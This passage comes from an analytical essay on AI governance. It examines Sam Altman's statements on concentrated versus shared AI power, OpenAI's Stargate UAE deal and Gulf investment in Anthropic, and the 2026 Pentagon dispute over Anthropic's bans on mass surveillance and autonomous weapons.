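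He also asked for a legal right to train models on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones lost this right, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". That goes too far, because American companies could still pay for licences, though the cost might be high and some owners might refuse. His other requests included tax credits and loans for data centres, which would move part of the risk to taxpayers, and quicker approval for federal agencies to buy AI tools.

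### New Delhi and the spring of 2026

In New Delhi, Altman said that the visions AI companies offer come down to "either unilateral control or decentralized power". His contrast was now between concentrated and shared control rather than between countries. Digital Watch's transcript of the speech contains no mention of the United States or China.

Altman argued that sharing control means accepting that some things will go wrong, so that one thing does not go "mega wrong", by which he meant irreversible totalitarian control. He said some people want "effective totalitarianism in exchange for a cure for cancer", a trade he thought was neither acceptable nor necessary. When reporters asked him about concentration of power the same day, he said it would be "disastrously bad" to put all AI power in one company or country, even in the name of safety, according to Rediff's *Sam Altman on AI Democratization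 & Power Concerns*. He wanted to "heavily democratise" AI by giving people the tools, despite the downsides.

The argument works if society can recover from whatever goes wrong, but it may not be able to recover from Altman's own example. He warned that anyone would be able to get open-source biology models that could help create new pathogens, and an engineered pandemic could be as bad as anything a central authority might do. His answer was "resilience", meaning that society as a whole must prepare defences in addition to the safeguards companies build into their models. How much control it is safe to share therefore depends on how good those defences are.

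Altman also said that people would probably need superintelligence to help design fair ways of governing it and to avoid problems such as very unequal access to compute. If so, the first company or country to build it would have it before the rules existed, and would be the first to get its advice on them. Altman expected that the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate on AI and respond quickly when circumstances change.

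Altman returned to the subject in a long blog post published hours after an attack on his home on 10 April (Wong, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home*). He wrote that laws and norms would change but "we have to work within the democratic process", even if it was messy and slow. Techmeme's *Sam Altman says "the democratic process must stay in control"* records, without a date, a post on X from the same spring in which he added that no private company should decide the fate of the world. On 26 April he published OpenAI's new principles. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role* quotes his promise to resist the technology's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few".

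### Whether Altman changed his mind

One explanation is that Altman changed his mind between 2024 and 2026. His statements on regulation did change. He had asked for regulation for years, but in March 2025 his company, OpenAI, wanted a voluntary scheme, and he later said in New Delhi that the world urgently needed regulation and safeguards.

OpenAI also seems to have moved from stressing the danger of Chinese models to opposing limits on open-source models, a group that includes them. In 2025 Lehane suggested that data centres in the top tier of countries might have to ban Chinese models that violated users' privacy and created security risks. In July 2026 OpenAI joined Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others in an open letter on open-source AI. Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* describes the letter as urging Washington not to restrict such models, and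 Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the companies meant it. The two requests don't strictly conflict, since a government can keep risky models out of sensitive data centres and leave them legal elsewhere.

Altman's belief in American leadership did not change. Four months before New Delhi, OpenAI (2025) advised the White House science office on maintaining America's lead through chips, data, talent and energy. Five months after New Delhi, Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, found him still describing a contest between democracies and authoritarian governments. He probably would not have returned to that argument by July if he had concluded in February that any one country's lead was dangerous.

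### Leading without monopolising

Altman's best defence is that a country can lead without keeping the technology to itself. The United States could have the best models and sell them to everyone, as it has long done with software. His 2024 call for a coalition with open access within it is consistent with his 2026 warning against centralisation.

Altman combined his call for American leadership with his warning about concentrated power in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. He argued that no single country should be left to dominate AI and proposed "a US-led international forum", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, assess risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. In another passage, quoted by Reece (2026), Altman wrote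 that the most important decisions should not fall to "a small number of companies in San Francisco".

So the statements are compatible on paper, but whether they are compatible in practice depends on what the leader shares. Suppose that three American companies supply the best AI to every country, and a billion people use it each day. Use would then be widespread, but control would remain concentrated, because the companies could change the models, raise the price or cut a customer off, and the American government could order them to. A member of Altman's forum that broke the rules could lose access in the same way, so it would matter a great deal whether the members wrote those rules together or the United States wrote them.

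OpenAI's principles are mostly about the use of AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman contrasted power held by a few companies with power spread among the people, but did not offer a varied field of competing providers as an alternative. He emphasized giving users access to AGI, though access to a model doesn't give a person a say in how its owner runs it.

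ICANN is a better precedent for Altman because the United States let it become independent. But ICANN does not own the computers that make up the internet. An international AI body could likewise agree on standards while American companies kept the chips and models.

Removing national caps on compute, as OpenAI proposed in a 2025 submission, would do more to share control, because a friendly country with its own large data centres could run open-weight models or train its own, and would be harder to cut off. The same submission would have shut China out entirely. Lehane's bottom tier denied access to "democratic AI systems" in general, which would have excluded Chinese patients and students as well as the Chinese army. Amodei at least wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

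Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay written after its author had a discussion with Altman, argues that the distribution of AI's power must be built into the technology from the start. It compares centralised routes to a decentralised future with bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule. This argument supports what Altman said in New Delhi, but it also counts against any plan in which one side first gains a commanding lead and shares power later. Altman's coalition could become such a plan if its leader delayed sharing power.

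### What he told each audience

A less charitable explanation is that Altman tells each audience what it wants to hear. OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration began with American dominance, and Lehane told Fox Business in *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* that the goal was to ensure the United States prevailed. In New Delhi, where a speech about American supremacy would have gone down badly, Altman said India was "well positioned to lead in AI" and mentioned that more than 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week. He stressed the democratic process in April, when he was responding to public anger about AI just after someone had attacked his home.

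The pattern is real, but speakers with consistent views also choose what to emphasise. Altman raised his worry about concentration with Americans as well as foreigners. Wheatley reported that Altman repeated it to an American podcaster in August, saying that people should "deeply control the future". In the Financial Times, he argued for American leadership and against domination to the same readers.

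OpenAI's actions in Washington are harder to explain as a matter of emphasis. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* welcomed his appeal to democracy but objected that when legislatures had tried to regulate AI, OpenAI had "fought them at every turn", including on SB 1047. A few days before the April post, OpenAI had published a paper of economic ideas for the age of superintelligence, from public wealth funds to a shorter working week, and invited people to choose among them "through the democratic process". Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that critics saw the paper as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Lobbying is part of the democratic process, and a company may oppose a bad bill without opposing all bills. But a company that wants elected representatives to make the rules should be able to name binding rules it has supported against its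 own interests.

OpenAI's requests in the summer of 2026 give mixed evidence on this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, reported that OpenAI wanted the US government to take a 5 percent stake in the company. The stake would give the public a share of the profits but far too few votes to control the company, and it would give the government a financial reason to regulate OpenAI leniently. It would also tie OpenAI more closely to one country.

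Altman's talks with the White House about "pacing" AI suggest the opposite. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), he discussed building tools that would let the government slow AI development if necessary. Such tools could hurt OpenAI badly, though only if a government used them. Axios judged that he was "trying to occupy both sides", since OpenAI backed investment in open AI models while selling closed ones. Common Dreams complained that he and other executives were shaping a White House order on AI in closed-door meetings, where voters could not see what they asked for.

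In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency, which is close to the bargain he described in New Delhi. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice, and cited a poll in which 57 percent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 percent wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction while the country put safeguards in place.

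## Democratic AI and the Gulf monarchies

OpenAI offers other governments what it calls democratic AI. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies led by Abu Dhabi, was the first to sign up. Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms for powerful AI, but his company, Anthropic, has since sold shares to an investment firm that Abu Dhabi's ruling family controls. OpenAI's decision to host data centres in the UAE is different from Anthropic's decision to take money from it, but both raise the question of which governments "democratic" excludes.

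### OpenAI's definition and the programme built on it

On 7 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) defined democratic AI as AI that "protects and incorporates long-standing democratic principles" in its development, use and deployment. Its three examples were freedom for people to choose how they use AI, no government use of AI to amass control, and a free market. These closely followed the principles Lehane had sent the White House in March.

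OpenAI expected these principles to spread the benefits of AI and discourage the concentration of power. It did not list elections, courts, opposition parties or a free press among them. Later in the announcement, it called respect for "democratic processes and human rights" critical but didn't make either a condition of joining.

Leaving out elections is defensible, because OpenAI can't make a customer hold them, but it can write a contract that forbids using ChatGPT to track dissidents. Someone still has to notice when a government breaks such a rule. In a democracy, reporters, judges and opposition politicians may find out and object. Where the government has silenced them, much of the noticing and objecting falls to the company selling the AI, which risks losing a customer if it complains.

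The definition came with a sales programme, OpenAI for Countries. The programme is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture with the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI offered each partner country help with building data centres there, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and a fund for local start-ups. It wanted ten projects in the first phase, all coordinated with the US government.

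Partner countries pay for much of this. Local investors and OpenAI both put money into the start-up fund, and the partner invests in Stargate's expansion elsewhere, which OpenAI described as an investment in "continued US-led AI leadership". A country that joins to become less dependent on others therefore helps finance the American lead. It gains some control over the buildings and the data in them, because they are on its territory. But OpenAI keeps control of the models, and offered partners customised access to ChatGPT without a copy of the weights or a vote on training.

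### Stargate UAE

A week after OpenAI launched the programme, President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The project was based on a new agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

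OpenAI then announced that it would take part in a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first OpenAI for Countries partnership. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* names the other partners as Oracle, SoftBank, Nvidia, the network equipment maker Cisco, and G42, an Emirati AI company. They planned to have the first 200 megawatts running in 2026. The UAE would also invest in Stargate's American sites and become the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI said the cluster could serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population.

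The US government's main contribution was access to chips. Trump rescinded the Biden administration's diffusion rule on the day he landed in Riyadh, at the start of the same trip, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). Amodei had supported the rule, and OpenAI had wanted to keep the rule's three tiers. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

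On 8 December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* and Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that builders had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. Engineers still had to test the power, cooling and machines before normal use could begin. The buildings will provide a fifth of the capacity planned for Stargate UAE and 4 percent of that planned for the whole campus.

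The later phases of Stargate UAE may not follow the original plan. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In an April video, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. Sources told Reuters that the UAE would probably spread the later phases across the country and was considering underground sites and air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, so the UAE's AI partnership with the United States now also has a military side.

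Despite the war, OpenAI signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November with the government, state investors and energy companies. Gulf funds were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

### How the UAE measures up

Freedom House, a research group in Washington, rates political rights and civil liberties worldwide. The UAE scored 18 out of 100 when OpenAI made the deal. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives it the same score, with 5 of 40 points for political rights and 13 of 60 for civil liberties. The seven hereditary rulers ultimately hold all executive, legislative and judicial authority. They ban political parties and allow limited elections only for a federal advisory body. The United States scored 81 in the same edition, its lowest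 since the 100-point system began, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index*.

Much of that score concerns elections and courts, which OpenAI's definition leaves out, so it is fairer to judge the deal by OpenAI's own three principles.

Nationwide access to ChatGPT probably gives people in the UAE more choice than they had. But Freedom House gives the country 1 out of 4 for people's freedom to express political views without fear of surveillance or retribution. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that speech that causes "damage to national unity" can bring life imprisonment or the death penalty. People who fear such punishment will be careful about what they ask a chatbot.

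OpenAI's choice of partner is hardest to reconcile with the principle that governments must not use AI to amass control. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The Intercept recounts that the New York Times exposed the messaging app ToTok in 2019 as a covert Emirati surveillance tool. The following year Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, linked the app to Tahnoun through G42. A former G42 engineer later told WIRED that AI analysed all the app's voice, video and text chats for what the government considered suspicious activity. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept.

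All of that happened before the deal, and it doesn't show that anyone has used OpenAI's models in the same way. But it is a reason why a promise about government use would need outside checks. The UAE government is likely to be one of the main users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models. According to The Straits Times, officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's.

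The Emirati side of the market can hardly be called free competition. Tahnoun also chairs MGX, the investment firm that G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched in 2024. According to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026), MGX owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. One unelected official runs the country's security policy, controls the company leading its biggest AI project, and chairs a firm that owns part of three leading American developers.

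In his 2024 article, Altman saw no third option besides AI led by democracies and AI led by authoritarian states. But an authoritarian state that hosts American AI and helps pay for it looks very much like a third option.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. Amodei later told staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates the message to 20 July 2025. WIRED obtained the message and published its contents.

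Amodei's main reason was the cost of competing. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in available capital and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. By June 2026, Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute, according to Semafor. He also complained that companies were gaining an advantage by getting ever closer to the Middle East, and that the United States had failed to prevent this "race to the bottom".

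Amodei told his staff that the investment would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", and give an authoritarian government some soft power over Anthropic. But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he called a "comms headache" and blamed on commentators who understood the issues poorly.

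Tangermann explains in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic Saying It’s...* that Amodei distinguished between taking money from Gulf states and building data centres there. He thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware, but he considered selling AI services to Gulf customers a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres there and enforced its acceptable use rules.

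The distinction has a practical basis. A shareholder has a claim on profits and perhaps some votes, but a government with a data centre on its territory can seize the chips. It may also be able to steal the weights of any model running there, because the chips must load the weights to run the model. If Anthropic serves a Gulf customer from a data centre in the United States, it can cut the customer off and keep the chips and the model.

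Gulf investment came in several steps:

- Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, QIA, joined a $13 billion funding round in 2025, according to EnterpriseAM.
- MGX co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026 that valued Anthropic at $380 billion.
- MGX and QIA both joined a $65 billion round in May, at a valuation of $965 billion. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported QIA's part.
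- MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

It isn't clear when MGX first invested in Anthropic. EnterpriseAM called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer before February 2026, but Varghese writes in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX already held a stake by then.

The Intercept guessed in June that MGX's stake in Anthropic was relatively small. A spokesperson put MGX's unrealised gain at about $20 billion on 19 November. The stake is worth that gain plus whatever MGX paid for it, so $20 billion is a minimum. That is about 1.3 percent of Anthropic at the valuation of about $1.5 trillion at which it sold shares that month. A stake of roughly that size would not let MGX control Anthropic, but it is a large holding for a firm chaired by a security chief.

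That profit weakens Amodei's distinction, because Abu Dhabi can spend it on data centres. G42 is a founding partner of MGX, and Tahnoun leads both, so gains on Anthropic shares could help pay for the kind of chips Amodei didn't want authoritarian governments to have. He could answer that money isn't what limits the UAE, which has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States but can buy only as many American chips as the US government permits. That answer holds as long as the government keeps strict limits on those purchases.

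MGX's influence over Anthropic depends on how hard its money would be to replace. In Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), people familiar with the February talks put MGX's possible investment at hundreds of millions of dollars in a round of more than $20 billion, or less than 5 percent of the total. If the final figure was similar, Anthropic could probably have found other investors, and a threat by MGX to withdraw would have had little force. But that would also mean Anthropic didn't need the money very much, which would undercut Amodei's main reason for taking it.

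Matthew Tokson, a University of Utah law professor who supports Anthropic's call for limits on chip exports, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake makes the company's stance against authoritarianism look more like "a cynical policy position" than sincere conviction. The memo shows that Amodei would compromise when capital was at stake, but it doesn't really show cynicism, since he admitted to his staff that doing so had drawbacks and set a limit. Anthropic was less open in public. Its May 2026 policy paper on staying ahead of authoritarian governments did not mention that one of them owned part of the company.

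Anthropic's rules on acceptable use also matter here. The Intercept found internet records showing that G42 and MGX had set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. The records don't show what anyone used the tools for. Anthropic may be able to see that, but outsiders can't check.

### The case for the deals

Defenders of the deals argue that the Gulf states will build AI anyway, so it is better for them to use American systems. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes how Washington can tie chips and investment to safeguards, align its partners with its security preferences and crowd out Chinese platforms. The UAE's agreement to cut its AI ties with China is some evidence that this works.

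The strength of the case for supplying the UAE with American chips depends on what China could have offered instead. Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips themselves, so the UAE could hardly have filled a 5-gigawatt campus with them. Defenders of the deal can answer that China will make more chips in time and that its open-weight models are available now. A country that builds its agencies and businesses around one supplier will also find it hard to switch later.

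The United States also needs somewhere to put data centres. It had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls that lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centres in their local area. In another survey, opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. AGSI describes Saudi Arabia and the UAE as competing for the projects that companies may now move abroad.

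This helps the companies build faster, but it is an awkward argument for democratic AI. Americans who block a data centre through a local council or a court are using the checks that are supposed to make a democratic lead safer, while people in Abu Dhabi can't vote out a government that approves one.

Defenders also say the United States can negotiate terms. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Washington relies on the Gulf to scale AI rapidly while Gulf states rely on Washington for advanced technology. For now the United States has more bargaining power, because the UAE needs more chips to fill its planned campus and will later need newer ones to replace them. Only 200 megawatts of the campus have been built, so American companies can manage without it. If they came to depend on several gigawatts there, the UAE could make demands of its own.

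This is why Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) asks which AI work can be done in which countries, and on what conditions, before the investments become too costly to reverse. A data centre that runs an older model for local hospitals contains little that a thief or a hostile government would want, while one that trains a frontier model contains weights that could give their holder military power. The United States could allow the first kind in Abu Dhabi and keep the second at home.

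Finally, each company can say that its rivals will take the money if it refuses. This was true for Anthropic. MGX invested in xAI and co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, so Abu Dhabi would have been in the industry even if Anthropic had refused. But if every company reasons this way, Abu Dhabi ends up with a share of them all. A common rule from Washington would have protected a company that wanted to refuse, and Amodei was right that the government had not provided one.

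### Democratic or aligned with Washington

Critics object that "democratic" has come to mean "on America's side". In the exchange Reuters described, the UAE gave up AI ties with China and promised to invest in the United States, but Reuters mentioned no commitment about how the government treats people at home. Phenomenal World describes Trump's Gulf policy as a transactional effort to enrich himself and make American firms more dominant. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to the White House also sorted countries largely by whether they kept American technology away from China. The coalition Amodei proposed in 2026 would face the same problem when deciding which countries to admit.

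A defender could accept this and say that democracies have often needed undemocratic allies. That is reasonable foreign policy, but it gives up part of the original argument. Voters, courts and legislatures can to some extent check a leader in the United States, but not in Abu Dhabi, so computing capacity that moves there is subject to fewer checks unless the contracts add some.

The terms of the deals would be strong evidence. If OpenAI or the US government can inspect how Emirati agencies use the models and suspend any agency that spies on dissidents, the principle about government control has some practical effect. A case in which either had suspended an agency for this would be even stronger evidence. If the contracts protect only the chips and the weights, the critics are right about the partnership's purpose.

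Washington's treatment of other countries would help show which reading is right. A democracy that buys Huawei equipment and a monarchy that refuses it might both ask for a million Nvidia chips. If only the monarchy gets them, alignment with Washington is what counts. The UAE's break with China can't settle the question, because Washington could be expected to demand it under either reading.

Researchers could also test ChatGPT by asking it the same questions about the ruling families, torture and banned parties from inside and outside the UAE, in Arabic and in English. Matching answers would support OpenAI's claim that it spreads freedom along with its product, while evasive answers inside the country would suggest that adapting ChatGPT to a culture includes complying with censorship. Freedom House's score is a weaker test because many other things affect a country's freedom. The score did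 not change in the first edition after the deal, but the data centre wasn't running yet.

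## Amodei's limits on democratic governments and the Pentagon dispute that tested them

Voters and courts can restrain the US government more than anyone can restrain Abu Dhabi's, but Amodei doubted that this would be enough once a democracy had powerful AI. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argued that democracies need AI to resist autocracies, which is why Anthropic supplies American defence and intelligence agencies. He also wanted limits on how those governments use it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* treats as the essay's central thesis the rule that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". A month after the essay, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cut off Anthropic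 for insisting on two such limits.

### What the rule forbids

Amodei applied the rule to four tools that he thought would help autocrats most: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advisers on strategy, which he compared to a "virtual Bismarck". He completely ruled out democracies using AI for mass surveillance of their own people or mass propaganda against them.

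Amodei acknowledged that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, already makes mass surveillance illegal in the United States. But he thought AI would create situations that existing law doesn't cover, so he proposed new civil liberties laws or even a constitutional amendment. That is a large request from someone who generally prefers light regulation and wrote earlier in the same essay that rules should "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done".

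Amodei treated the use of autonomous weapons and AI strategists as a matter of judgement, because a democracy may need both to defend itself. His main worry about the weapons was having too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Some cases are easy to decide under this rule. Suppose an interior ministry legally buys the location records of every phone in the country and has an AI list everyone who went to an opposition rally. The list does nothing for national defence, and it gives the government power over citizens that once would have required thousands of clerks. The rule forbids this even if the legislature has allowed it, because Amodei judges a use by its effect on the country, not by whether it is legal.

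Limits are harder to set for air defence. Suppose an autocracy sends ten thousand drones at a democracy's coast. No human crew could approve every shot in time, so the defenders let their own drones choose and destroy targets. This represses nobody, and a country that refused to build such a system might lose the war. But a president who lost an election could send the same drones over the capital without needing any soldier to agree.

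Amodei's rule restricts how governments use AI, but here the danger begins as soon as the government owns the weapon. His remark about fingers on the button is more helpful because it suggests counting the people who would have to cooperate. A government could build the swarm to fly only in a set zone for a few hours, and only after officers in separate services had each released it. The swarm could still react at machine speed within those limits. In a surprise attack, though, commanders would want to need fewer people's approval, and each person they removed would bring the system closer to what Amodei feared.

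Amodei's limits mostly protect citizens from their own government and do little to stop one state from dominating others. He considered it legitimate to use the same tools against autocracies, and wanted democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about keeping chips from China, but wrote that the country most likely to impose its will on others with AI "would presumably be the United States". Thezvi also thought that drawing a line has to be painful if it is going to work.

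### The contract and the two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of how their relationship with Anthropic broke down is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She based most of it on facts that neither side disputed.

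The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Agencies used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, under looser terms than the public gets. They could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

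Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military was running it. If an officer had used Claude to track protesters, the company might have learned of it from press reports. The Decoder pointed out that Anthropic reached some classified networks through Palantir, a data company whose tools US immigration officers use to track down migrants. The Decoder said this did not fundamentally contradict Amodei's red lines, but his products could still help strengthen autocracy in the US.

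In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. The dispute did not cover propaganda aimed at Americans, which Amodei had also ruled out in his essay.

Amodei gave the Pentagon a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what it can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and that a mistake could have grave consequences.

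The argument about weapons is mostly about engineering and would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough, while the argument about surveillance gets stronger as the models improve. But the surveillance argument depends on a claim that the law is out of date, which the legislature normally decides in a democracy. People who object to a company setting limits on a government therefore have a better case on surveillance than on weapons, even though surveillance is the use that Amodei condemned outright in his essay.

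From December to early March, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it.

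Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the department from working with it, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the military must get rid of a supply chain risk, while the Defense Production Act is for things it can't do without.

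On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

### The government's sanctions

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed six months for departments that already relied on it, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence.

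Hegseth's ban on contractors was a much bigger threat to Anthropic than losing the agreement. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2 percent of the company's 2025 revenue. But many companies sell to the military. In its lawsuit, Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

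Other agencies obeyed within days. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and a State Department official told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter designating it a supply chain risk the same day.

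Also on 4 March, The Information published a memo Amodei had written to staff within hours of the ban. He called the safeguards in OpenAI's rival deal "safety theater", and suggested that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because the company hadn't supported Trump and had supported AI regulation. The next day Anthropic published Amodei's apology for the memo. In it, he repeated that no private company should take part in operational decisions, which he called "the role of the military".

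### What OpenAI agreed to

Altman had announced OpenAI's deal for classified work on 27 February, the day of the ban. In a post on X quoted by The Intercept (2026), he listed "prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance" and human responsibility for the use of force among OpenAI's most important safety principles. He wrote that the Pentagon agreed with them and that they were in the contract. OpenAI appeared to have secured in a day terms that Anthropic had sought unsuccessfully for months.

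OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) prints part of the contract. The Pentagon may use the models "for all lawful purposes", almost exactly the wording Anthropic had refused. The clause on autonomous weapons bars the models from controlling them independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI's original text ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data that the government has bought. That would cover the earlier example of the ministry with the phone records. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement to use its models. But the new clause applies only to intentional surveillance, and Amodei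 had also worried about what Claude might collect by accident.

OpenAI relied on technical controls as well as wording. It runs the models in the cloud, so the military gets no copy to install on a drone. It also keeps its own safety filters running, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. OpenAI says these controls let it verify that nobody crosses its red lines, which Anthropic could not do. But cloud deployment alone doesn't prevent autonomous warfare. A model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to weapons over a network, and OpenAI's filters or staff would have to detect this.

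OpenAI can change its filters while the military is using its models, whereas Anthropic could do nothing to Claude after delivering it. This makes the case against Anthropic look strange, because Pentagon officials feared a supplier that could interfere with military operations, and by that measure OpenAI would be the bigger risk.

OpenAI also claimed that its contract locks in today's surveillance and weapons rules, even if the government later loosens them. If so, OpenAI could hold the military to an old law after Congress had voted for a new one, which is close to what critics accuse Anthropic of wanting. The published extract of the contract may not go that far. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date but refers elsewhere to "applicable law", which the Pentagon could take to mean whatever law is in force at the time.

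Outsiders can't check how any of this works in classified systems, and The Intercept warned readers not to expect proof. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, written as details emerged over the weekend after the announcement, said OpenAI's claim about surveillance appeared "misleading at best".

OpenAI told the government that its rival Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company.

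### Two lawsuits and two answers

The Pentagon had excluded Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, it challenged its exclusion under a 2010 procurement law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It also asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review its exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

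The courts disagreed from the start. Lin ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, while the case was still in progress. On 8 April, when the United States was at war with Iran, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

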